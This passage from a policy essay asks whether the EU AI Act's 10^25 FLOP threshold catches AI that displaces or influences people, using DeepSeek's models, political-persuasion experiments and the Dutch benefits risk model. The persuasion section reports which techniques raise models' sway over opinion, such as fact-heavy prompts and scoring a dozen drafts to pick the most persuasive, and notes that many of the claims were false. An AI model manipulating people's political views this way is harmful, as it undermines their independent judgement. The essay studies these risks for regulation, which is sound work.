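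OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the training compute of the models V3 rivalled. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite an estimate that GPT-4, released in 2023, was probably the first model above 10^25 FLOP. Its leading successors very likely passed that line too. If so, V3 came close to matching models above the line with at most a third of 10^25 FLOP.

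It is harder to establish how many people used V3 and R1. By the spring of 2025 the law firm Pinsent Masons was calling DeepSeek a mainstream app, but the app is only one way of using these models. A company can run the parameters on its own machines without telling anyone, and a software firm can build them into a product without its buyers ever knowing. By the autumn of 2026, regulators were worried that companies were unwittingly taking on risk by adopting cheap Chinese tools or "open-source" software that relies on Chinese models, according to Hodge (2026) in *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*.

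According to The Decoder, a technology news site, every model DeepSeek released between V3 and April 2026, including R1, kept the V3 design. For sixteen months, DeepSeek products used around the world were therefore based on a design first trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This case supports the claim that sub-threshold systems could cause a substantial part of the displacement, but it doesn't show that any employer replaced anyone with V3 or R1. Guo and colleagues also note that R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators. A system that can only write text replaces fewer clerks than one that can look up a file and update it.

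### DeepSeek's position under the AI Act

V3 and R1 are clearly general-purpose models, but they fall below the 10^25 threshold for presuming systemic risk, so DeepSeek owes only the lighter duties unless the Commission designates them. If its models count as open source, DeepSeek may also be exempt from the documentation duties, though not the copyright ones. CSIS's *DeepSeek*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, treats R1's open-source status as debatable. Because V3 and R1 were on the market before August 2025, DeepSeek has until August 2027 to comply with whichever duties apply.

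Bertuzzi (2025) reported in January 2025, citing an internal document, that the EU's AI Office was monitoring DeepSeek closely. The worries were government surveillance, military uses, misuse by malicious actors, and a race in which competitors would neglect safety, but did not include a general dependence on cheap AI.

In Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that many models had probably passed the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. These developments gave reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it. Regnier's answer was to adjust it over time and add benchmarks. The law firm thought the Commission would very likely consider designating a mainstream app like DeepSeek whatever its compute, but no designation has followed.

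The European Commission says in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for designation. This would have weighed against designating R1 but may weigh towards designating later DeepSeek models. Another criterion is the number of registered users, which leaves out people who run a downloaded copy because they don't have to register.

The duties that apply below 10^25 FLOP have some force. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent some of its August 2026 requests to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. DeepSeek could receive such a request regardless of how much compute it used for training, but a summary of training data does not affect how many people a model replaces.

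### The successors in 2026

In April 2026 DeepSeek released previews of two models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, under the permissive MIT licence. The company's documentation (DeepSeek, 2026) gives their sizes but not their training compute. The engineers' report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the token counts, so the same arithmetic can be used to estimate the compute.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute |
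|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Flash (April 2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Pro (April 2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

V4-Pro's pre-training compute is 3% below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so post-training probably determines whether the total exceeds it. *DeepSeek V4*, an independent explainer site, gives no post-training figure for V4, but it puts the post-training of V3.2, a 2025 model, at more than 10% of the compute used for pre-training. Another 10% would bring V4-Pro to about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP.

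DeepSeek's post-training complicates the count. It trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then trained a single model to imitate them. The exclusion for distillation probably does not apply, because the specialists came from DeepSeek's own base model, so DeepSeek would have to count them. Because there is also a 30% tolerance, it could honestly report a total above or below the threshold.

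V4-Flash is clearly below the threshold, at a quarter of its level. It is more troubling than V4-Pro for anyone who relies on compute to find the systems that displace people. DeepSeek's engineers report that, when given plenty of time to reason, Flash performs comparably on reasoning tests to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which OpenAI and Google released in late 2025. Flash knows fewer facts than V4-Pro and does worse on the hardest agent tasks.

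It is also cheap. The news site gentic.news lists prices of $0.14 per million tokens read and $0.28 per million written for Flash, against $1.74 and $3.48 for Pro. Suppose a company receives a million customer letters a year, each taking 1,000 tokens to read and 500 to answer. Flash would answer them all for about $280 and Pro for about $3,500. Reasoning before each answer would raise both bills several times, but they would still be less than one clerk's salary.

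### Why the compute needed for a given ability falls

V4-Flash took less compute to train than V3, but on most of DeepSeek's internal tests its base model beats the base model of V3.2, which kept V3's design. Researchers call this kind of gain algorithmic efficiency. Developers get more out of each operation, for example by routing each token through a small part of the network, choosing better data, or training a small model on a stronger one's answers. These gains tend to come from separate inventions, so a smooth annual rate is only an average.

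Image recognition is the best-studied case. Pilz and colleagues cite research showing that the compute needed to match a 2012 system fell by 97.7% in seven years, and later work showing that it halved every nine months. Estimates for language models vary far more, and include reductions of about threefold a year, about sixfold, and 16- to 60-fold. Much of the disagreement is over what to count. Low estimates typically include only better algorithms for pre-training. The highest compare a frontier model with a later, smaller model that matches its benchmark scores, so they also include distillation, gains from post-training, and any tuning to the benchmarks.

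*Small models, big threats* gives a sense of how quickly that second kind of figure can change. Its author, Prateek Puri of the research organisation RAND, used test results for more than 5,000 open models to estimate how large a model had to be to reach a given average score. For a score of 35%, the required size fell about tenfold in a year. Size does not determine training compute, because a developer can train a small model for longer. Puri also warns that developers may have fitted some models to the tests.

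If a developer first reaches a new ability with C FLOP of training compute, and the compute required falls by a factor of r each year, the requirement stays above a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP for log(C / 10^25) / log(r) years.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Ability first reached at 10^26 FLOP | Ability first reached at 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (halves every nine months) | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
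| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

At the slowest of these rates, the threshold covers a new ability for several years. At the fastest, an ability that first appears at 10^26 FLOP can appear in an unregulated model within seven months. I would not rely on either extreme, but even the middle rows leave little time compared with how long legislation takes.

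### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues combine algorithmic efficiency with the falling price of chips. They call the result compute efficiency, meaning how much performance a developer gets per dollar of training compute. One of their examples is an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Improvements in compute efficiency have two effects. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys more performance, so those already spending the most get further ahead in absolute terms. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a middling company and a small research group, each with a constant budget. The large investor reaches some capability X first. The company reaches it later, when the investor already has something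 stronger, and the research group reaches it last.

The model assumes that each group uses only what it trains itself. DeepSeek's releases violate that assumption, because a company with no training budget can download V4-Flash on the day it appears. Heim and Pilz acknowledge elsewhere that publishing a model's parameters spreads its capabilities widely and irreversibly. The access effect therefore understates how fast a capability reaches small users once one developer with a moderate budget gives it away.

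The most useful part of the paper for gradual disempowerment is its discussion of performance ceilings. On some tasks, better performance eventually stops being useful. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a better digit reader would be worth almost nothing. At such a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, and the leaders' advantage disappears. Routine office work may well have such ceilings. If a letter correctly tells a customer when a refund will arrive, a stronger model would not make it much better, so the buyer will choose a model on price.

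In other fields people compete directly, so a small advantage is very valuable. Pilz and colleagues name financial trading, litigation, and the competition for audiences. Customers in these fields have reason to pay for the best model available, which will usually be above the line. Heim and Koessler suggest that more capable models attract more reliance. That seems right for competitive work but doubtful for routine work, which is what most of the clerks do. Large developers may keep some of the routine work too, since a firm that already uses Google's office software may take whatever model comes with it.

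### Early warning

Defenders of thresholds have a good reply, which is that a threshold at the frontier gives governments early warning if new abilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute and only later in models trained with less. It then matters little that V4-Flash is below the threshold, provided regulators examined models with the same abilities before its release. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the interval between an ability's discovery and its wide availability the "critical period", and they want leading developers to share information with governments during it so that society can prepare. On this view, the first-filter defence also covers diffuse risks.

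A training-compute threshold can also be applied before a model is released. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, cites this as an advantage over user numbers and demonstrated impact. If the loss of influence is as hard to reverse as Kulveit and co-authors think, an indicator available before deployment is worth having even if it is crude.

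The critical period is now short. DeepSeek's engineers estimate, from benchmarks of their own product, that V4-Pro trails the best closed models by three to six months. If the true figure is about four months, a government that learned of a new ability on the day of release would have only that long before anyone could download a model with a similar ability. Notification during training would add a few months. The EU's delay to most of its high-risk rules is sixteen months by itself.

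However, institutions can take years to reorganise around an available model. A ministry needs budgets, contracts and new procedures before it can process benefit claims with fewer people. For gradual disempowerment, the useful warning time is therefore the model lag plus the time institutions take to adopt, which could be long enough to pass a law. Heim and Pilz were thinking of malicious users, who need no procurement process. On timing, their argument works better for slow institutional change than for the dangers they had in mind.

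The harder problem is that the warning need not cover displacement, which is not among the four risks that signatories of the EU's code must always assess. A developer could pass every test for those risks with a model that does a caseworker's whole job. The AI Office could in principle fix this by asking developers for results on this sort of ability, which they already measure. DeepSeek's V4 report, for example, includes a section on white-collar tasks.

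Even a perfect test of office skills would show only that AI could do the work, not whether employers would use it to assist staff or replace them. If a government received a warning each time models matched clerks at a skill, it would get a great many warnings, and most would not help it decide where to look.

For some tasks, the warning is also already in the past. Frontier models could write a passable customer letter in 2023. Since then the price has fallen, and no threshold triggers a notification when that happens. Puri notes that OpenAI charged $120 per million tokens of output for GPT-4 in early 2023, and roughly a fifteenth of that for GPT-4.1, which performs about as well on many benchmarks. If falling prices drive the replacement of staff, it may speed up years after the last relevant advance in frontier models.

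Other systems are never at the frontier of training compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. Pilz and colleagues mention it as an exception to their expectation that dangerous abilities appear first in large general models. A narrow program that scores insurance claims is the same kind of exception, and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would not flag it.

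Puri considers whether regulators could lower their compute limits to catch the small models that criminals use. He finds that ordinary jobs, such as transcribing calls in a customer centre, filtering spam or training a recommendation engine, need more compute than the fraud and disinformation campaigns he simulated, so a limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would disrupt legitimate work. Puri counts the call centre as legitimate work, but it is also one of the places to watch for gradual disempowerment. A lower limit would cover call centres along with spam filters and protein research, but regulators could not tell from it which of these uses had left people with less say.

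## Experiments on political persuasion by models of different sizes

DeepSeek's models, trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, came close to the frontier on benchmarks, but benchmarks do not measure influence over people, as persuasion experiments partly do. Kulveit and co-authors expect people to lose influence over culture as machines produce more of the arguments and stories that shape beliefs. A chatbot that changes a voter's mind is a small, measurable case of this. If persuasive power rose steeply with training compute, a compute threshold would identify the systems with the most influence over beliefs, even though legislators chose it for other reasons.

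Most of the evidence comes from one group of researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about one issue from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statements again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final rating between these participants and a control group who had no such conversation. An effect of 10 points means that average agreement was 10 points higher than in the control group, not that 10% of people changed sides.

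Participants could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, but the average conversation ran to seven exchanges and nine minutes.

### What ten times the compute adds

Larger models usually get better post-training too, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. The researchers therefore fine-tuned open-weight models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters on the same 100,000 everyday conversations. Pre-training these models took between 7 × 10^21 and almost 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The researchers also tested finished commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, for which they had to rely on outside estimates of compute.

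Across all the models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among the models with identical fine-tuning, the gain was 1.83 points. Among the commercial models, it was 0.32 points, with an interval of −1.18 to 1.85, so the researchers could not tell whether more compute made these models more persuasive.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, and the August 2024 version, which probably took the same pre-training compute, moved it by 8.6. GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 10.5 points with perhaps five times the compute of GPT-4o, and Grok-3 by 9.1 points with about twelve times. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o after pre-training made more difference than the extra compute used for either larger model.

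The table compares the other gains with the gain from compute. The last column gives the increase in compute that would produce the same gain, at 1.59 points per tenfold increase.

| Change | Gain in points | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Adding personal information about the listener | 0.43 | 2-fold |
| Ten times the training compute | 1.59 | 10-fold |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 | 28-fold |
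| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.32 | 29-fold |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 160-fold |

These equivalents are rough because of the interval around the slope. The instruction to use facts could have the same effect as anything from a 12-fold to a 140-fold increase in compute, and even the low end is large for a few lines of text that anyone can write.

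These results partly support compute thresholds, since training compute helps predict persuasive power. The largest model in the study took about 65,000 times as much compute as the smallest, which at the measured slope corresponds to a difference of 7.6 points, compared with the 9.4 points by which the average conversation in the experiments moved opinion. But persuasive power rises smoothly with the logarithm of compute, with no jump at 10^25 FLOP or anywhere else that a regulator could use to set a cutoff.

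Some conversations seem to have been more persuasive mainly because they contained more factual claims. Each additional claim that a fact-checker could verify was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The claims did not have to be true, and when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With fine-tuning held constant, larger models were more accurate, but this advantage disappeared among the commercial models. GPT-4.5 got more than 30% of its claims wrong in one experiment, about the same share as a model with 8 billion parameters.

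A separate team found that the factual prompt did not help every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people and two American policy issues, using the same prompt. It made Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok more persuasive but roughly halved the effect of GPT-5. The 28-fold figure is therefore an average over particular models, and a campaign would have to test which instructions work best with the model it uses. Chen and colleagues also found stable differences between developers, with Claude the most persuasive and Grok the least, which a training-compute threshold that all these models exceeded would not capture.

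### A small model with a large helper

Of the 2025 results, the one for Llama 3.1 8B looks worst for compute thresholds. This open-weight model from Meta took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP to pre-train, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. It moved opinion by about 6 points with ordinary fine-tuning and about 9 after persuasion training, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on large commercial models.

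The details make this less clear-cut:

1. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations until it could predict how far a given reply would shift the listener's opinion.
2. At each turn, the small model drafted at least 12 replies.
3. The GPT-4o copy scored the drafts, and the listener saw only the one with the highest score.

The system therefore included a model that ran on OpenAI's servers and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, well above the EU's threshold. A smaller scoring model might have worked nearly as well, but the researchers did not report testing one. They did fine-tune the open-weight models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier dialogues, a method that needs no scoring model during the conversation. This added 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

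So the experiment does not show that a sub-threshold system can match a frontier model unaided. The better evidence for a coverage gap is that a model that can run on a laptop, with no persuasion training, had roughly two-thirds of GPT-4o's persuasive effect.

The result also shows a limit of any rule that assesses one model at a time. Generating a dozen replies and using a scoring model to pick one multiplies the inference compute but leaves the small model's training compute unchanged. A regulator who checked only that training compute would learn nothing about the scoring model.

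### Single messages

Much political persuasion is one-way, as in leaflets, posts and emails. In the earlier *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 messages of about 200 words on ten American policy issues. They showed the messages to part of a sample of 25,982 US adults. Persuasiveness again rose with the logarithm of model size, measured here in parameters. A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points, and a tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points.

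On a logarithmic curve, each further point of persuasion requires multiplying model size again, so the leading models gained little from being larger. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest commercial models in the study, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to the compute figures in the 2025 paper, pre-training Qwen1.5-7B took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixtieth of the EU's threshold. None of the models significantly outperformed human-written messages.

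Hackenburg and colleagues then examined why the larger models were more persuasive. The only feature that explained the advantage was whether a message was legible, on topic, and on the correct side of the issue. Message length, readability, and moral or emotional language did not. The smallest models often failed to meet this basic standard, while the leading ones always met it. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the effect of size was no longer significant. They expected persuasiveness to level off soon for messages of this kind, but warned that they had not designed the experiment to establish the cause.

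The 2025 experiments found no sign that persuasiveness in conversation, where a model has to answer objections and produce new evidence on request, levels off as models get larger. Conversations were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message by the same model. A compute threshold is close to irrelevant for one-way messages, because models far below 10^25 FLOP had already caught up with larger ones in 2024, but it still has some relevance for conversation.

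### Against expert humans

For gradual disempowerment, whether a model is more persuasive than a smaller model matters less than whether it is more persuasive than the people it might replace. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a preprint released in June 2026 and since revised, tested this in four experiments. Humans and AI models tried to persuade 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

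The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters was reliably better than the AI. Coaching the debaters with the same AI did not significantly improve their results.

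The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

This matters for compute thresholds because small models write quickly too. The preprint tested only models from leading developers, so nobody knows how a small one would have done against the debaters. Judging by the 2025 slope, a model with a hundredth of the compute would probably lose about 3.2 points, which is less than the 4.6-point lead over the debaters. This estimate could easily be wrong by a point or two, because the slope comes from older models and a different control group.

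AI was also better than the canvassers at raising donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for seven years. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and one with a canvasser by 7 pence.

However, changing people's attitudes more does not necessarily change their actions more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 UK adults were asked to sign real petitions under their own names. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But across combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signatures was close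 to zero. The factual prompt changed attitudes most but was the least effective of eight strategies at getting signatures. AI changed attitudes mostly among people who had disagreed, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed. The slope of 1.59 points describes opinions, and there is no good reason to assume that it holds for actions.

### From a paid survey to a society

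These experiments measure how paid participants respond to talking with a chatbot about politics, which most voters don't do. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Chatbots do well on acceptance, but traditional campaign methods are much easier to scale. The researchers concluded that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democratic societies, and that the risk would probably grow as more people used them.

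Hackenburg and his co-authors largely accept this. In the 2025 study they called voluntary attention perhaps the most important constraint, and in the 2026 preprint they add that people who sign up for such studies may respond differently from those who would not. They also point out that exposure to digital content tends to vary far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure. But they note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and that campaigns reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters, so people may encounter AI persuasion without looking for it.

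If models differ most in exposure, training compute is a poor guide to their total influence. Suppose that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP moves opinion by 9.4 points per conversation, the average in the 2025 experiments. At the measured slope, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would move it by 7.8 points. The smaller model would have the same total effect with about 20% more conversations, and a popular app can easily have a hundred times as many users as an unpopular one.

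The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In a longer follow-up in the 2026 preprint, 2,782 people rated the same statements again after five to ten months. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

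Hackenburg and colleagues reply that inattentive answers or a wish to please the researchers can't easily explain an effect that is still visible after months. They add that people may talk to AI many times, and that nobody has tested whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because the cultural part of Kulveit's argument concerns constant exposure over years, as when someone talks to a companion chatbot every evening. If people have only one conversation, the consequences for compute thresholds are small. If the advantage of larger models fades at the same rate as the overall effect, ten times the compute would make a difference of about 0.2 points after ten months.

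A sceptic can also argue that if both parties in an election use equally good chatbots, their efforts may cancel out. The experiments cannot settle this, because each participant heard from only one persuader, arguing one side. The preprint responds that equal access would still leave power with the companies that build the models, since they can decide which positions a model will argue for. It also allows that cheap persuasion could instead help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer rivals.

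If the persuasive effects of opposing campaigns' chatbots cancelled out, that would be reassuring about election results but much less so about gradual disempowerment. Two campaigns that replaced their canvassers with chatbots might leave the vote unchanged, but neither would still need volunteers who believed in the cause, and volunteers can refuse to make an argument they think is wrong.

### What a line at 10^25 FLOP would catch

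Based on the compute estimates in the 2025 paper, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and the largest Llama models. It would not cover Llama 3 70B, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or any smaller model in the study. At the measured slope, a model with DeepSeek-V3's compute would be only 0.8 points less persuasive than one trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP. A model with V4-Flash's compute would be 2.5 points less persuasive than one trained with 10^26 FLOP, and a good prompt adds about that much.

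Lowering the threshold to 10^23 FLOP would cover all but the three smallest models in the 2025 study. The regulator would mostly be adding less persuasive models, up to 3.2 points below a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, along with many chatbots that nobody uses for politics.

The existing compute threshold covers the companies best placed to make a model persuasive. The largest gain in persuasiveness in the experiments came from OpenAI's own post-training, and all the models that beat the debaters came from large developers. Existing duties also come closer to covering persuasion than any other part of gradual disempowerment, because signatories of the EU's code must always assess harmful manipulation. It is less clear whether that requirement covers a chatbot that persuades people by giving them forty mostly accurate claims in ten minutes.

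The training-compute threshold does not cover the choices a campaign makes for itself, such as the prompt, the use of a model to score replies, and the number of voters it contacts. Writing a prompt uses no training compute, so it does not make the campaign a provider under the EU's guidelines. A party could use either V4-Flash or GPT-4o to text every voter in the country, with instructions to argue with facts, and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would put no duty on the party.

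## The Dutch childcare benefits risk model

Even the smallest model in the persuasion experiments took about 7 × 10^21 FLOP to pre-train. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a far smaller model to choose which benefit claims its staff should check. People outside the Netherlands often know it as the algorithm behind the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authority wrongly demanded large repayments from tens of thousands of parents. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Official inquiries only partly support the claim that the model was behind the scandal. If they fully supported it, critics of compute thresholds would have an excellent example of the harm a tiny model can do when used in the wrong place.

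### How the system worked

The Netherlands pays childcare and rent benefits in advance and settles the exact amount after the year ends. Anyone who received too much has to repay it. Toeslagen, the benefits department, then part of the tax authority, built the model to find mistakes before the money went out. State secretary Alexandra van Huffelen explained the monthly routine to parliament in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021):

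1. Staff loaded all draft benefit decisions into the model, with extra data such as the number of people registered at an address.
2. The model gave each draft a score from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% scored below 0.2.
3. The department took the highest scores, as many as its caseworkers had time for.
4. A caseworker checked each of these claims against the law and asked for documents if something looked wrong. Meanwhile, the department held back the new benefit or the requested increase, sometimes for months.

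The caseworkers did not know the score or why they had been given the case.

The model's inputs for childcare benefit included income, benefit debts, whether the applicant had a partner, the number of children, the type of childcare, its distance from home, and whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The model gave someone with a Dutch and a Moroccan passport the same score as someone with only a Dutch one, although some accounts, such as Clifford Chance's *Dutch government fraud scandal leads to record breaking GDPR fine* (2022), link the algorithm to dual nationality. Keeping records of dual nationality was a separate offence by the tax authority, which should have deleted them in 2014 but still held them for 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

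The department's data protection impact assessment, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling* (2021), shows that the model was a simple scorecard, much like the ones banks use for loans. Each answer earned a number of points, and the total gave the risk. Staff set the points with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, using thousands of past claims that caseworkers had marked right or wrong. Early on they lacked good examples, so they marked a batch of claims as correct because the claimants had reported no changes for a long time. Later they added the results of checks that the model itself had prompted. The training data also reflected the department's strict reading of the law, because claims that failed under that reading counted as wrong.

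### Whom it selected and how many it harmed

The ministry compared the people the model selected with everyone who received the benefit, in its April 2022 *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. These are the averages for childcare benefit from 2015 to 2019:

| | Selected for a check | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Applicant's yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
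| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Monthly working hours needed to justify the claim | 147 | 57 |

Part of the difference has an innocent explanation, because people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and risk the largest repayments. But the department also used the age of a person's citizen service number to estimate how long they had lived in the country. Half of the selected childcare applicants had held their number for two years or less, while the median for all recipients was 28 years. So the childcare model still singled out recent immigrants after staff removed nationality from it in October 2018.

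The number of families harmed by the model is much harder to establish than the number harmed by the scandal. The department's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), reports almost 93,000 selected applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit. Caseworkers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases. Van Huffelen told parliament that the department wrongly corrected benefits when parents did not send documents or staff failed to register them properly, so that rate does not measure the model's accuracy. Of the roughly 80,000 people selected, about 5,500 are also officially recognised victims of the scandal. This overlap does not show that the model caused their losses, and it suggests that most of the recognised victims got into trouble in some other way.

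The same study tested whether caseworkers treated these people more harshly than others. Staff who had not worked on the original cases reviewed 1,200 files the model had selected and 1,200 from other checks. Half of the second group were childcare claims the department had picked only because the amounts were high. Caseworkers telephoned the applicant or a third party in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. When childcare applicants had not fully answered a request for documents, caseworkers sent reminders to 71 of 221 in the model's group and 14 of 197 in the comparison group. When they sent no reminder, the department went straight to cutting or stopping the benefit.

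So the treatment was harsh, but no harsher for people the model had picked. The evidence is weaker for rent benefit because the comparison group was unsuitable. The researchers did not judge whether individual decisions were correct. Two outside professors checked the design and results.

The severity came from officials and the courts. Officials enforced a strict reading of the law, under which a small mistake could cost a parent the whole year's benefit, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld that reading until October 2019. The model directed more of this severity at poor, single and foreign parents. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the department had not corrected for bias and that use of the model had led to unequal treatment and stigma.

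### How it ended

The first warnings came from small organisations. According to the Dutch tax publisher Nextens, a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax authority kept a spreadsheet of parents' second nationalities. A nursery in Almere complained after half of its parents lost their benefit. Journalists at RTL Nieuws and *Trouw* investigated, as did the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, later said the tax authority had misled his staff several times and had not always told the truth at once, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

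The department last ran the model in November 2019, because it needed its caseworkers to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. In July 2020 its managers abandoned the model for good because it did not comply with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. That month, the data protection authority ruled that using nationality in the model had been unlawful and discriminatory, and that less intrusive means had been available. The authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* describes a further fine of €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

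### How much compute it took

Toeslagen had no reason to record the model's training compute, but an upper bound is easy to estimate. Fitting a logistic regression means repeating one calculation until the coefficients stop changing. With n past claims and k columns of data, each round takes about 2 × n × k² FLOP, and other steps add little.

Generous assumptions are a million claims, where the ministry speaks of thousands, a thousand columns, and a hundred rounds, where about ten usually suffice:

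2 × 10^6 × (10^3)² × 100 = 2 × 10^14 FLOP

If staff had fitted 100 trial versions each of the childcare and rent models in each of the 80 months, the 16,000 fits would have taken about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. That is about one three-millionth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The true figure is almost certainly far lower. With 10,000 claims, 50 columns and ten rounds, one fit takes 5 × 10^8 FLOP, which an office computer can do in a fraction of a second.

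The hardware also suggests that training used far less compute than the threshold. The team at first had to store its files on a separate PC and only later had a shared server system. A machine running at 10^11 FLOP/s day and night for all 80 months would have performed about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, a 500,000th of the threshold.

No plausible compute threshold could cover such a system without also covering a great deal of routine statistics in banks, hospitals and universities.

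### The AI Act's rules on uses

The AI Act covers systems used in benefit decisions regardless of their training compute. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and migration. One entry covers systems that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

The AI Act exempts systems that merely prepare a decision, but never if they profile people, as the GDPR defines profiling. A department therefore could not claim the exemption for a profiling model by arguing that it only picks files for a person to read. The Dutch impact assessment concluded that the risk model did profile applicants in that sense, but that the GDPR's restriction on fully automated decisions did not apply because a caseworker reviewed each selected claim. The AI Act would therefore have covered a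 model that the GDPR's restriction did not.

The one doubt is whether such a simple model counts as an AI system under the Act. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on that definition exclude some uses of logistic regression as basic data processing. But the guidelines are not binding, and a model that staff trained on past cases to predict people's errors seems to do more than that. If a court disagreed, the Act would not cover this model because of its simplicity.

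Assuming the Act applied, Toeslagen would have had the duties of both provider and user, because it built the system it used. Its conduct fell well short of those duties.

| Duty for high-risk systems | What Toeslagen did |
|---|---|
| Examine training data for bias | Marked unchecked claims as correct, and did not seriously examine whom the model selected until late 2019 |
| Let the people who oversee the system understand its output and overrule it | Let caseworkers decide each claim, but told them neither the score nor the reason |
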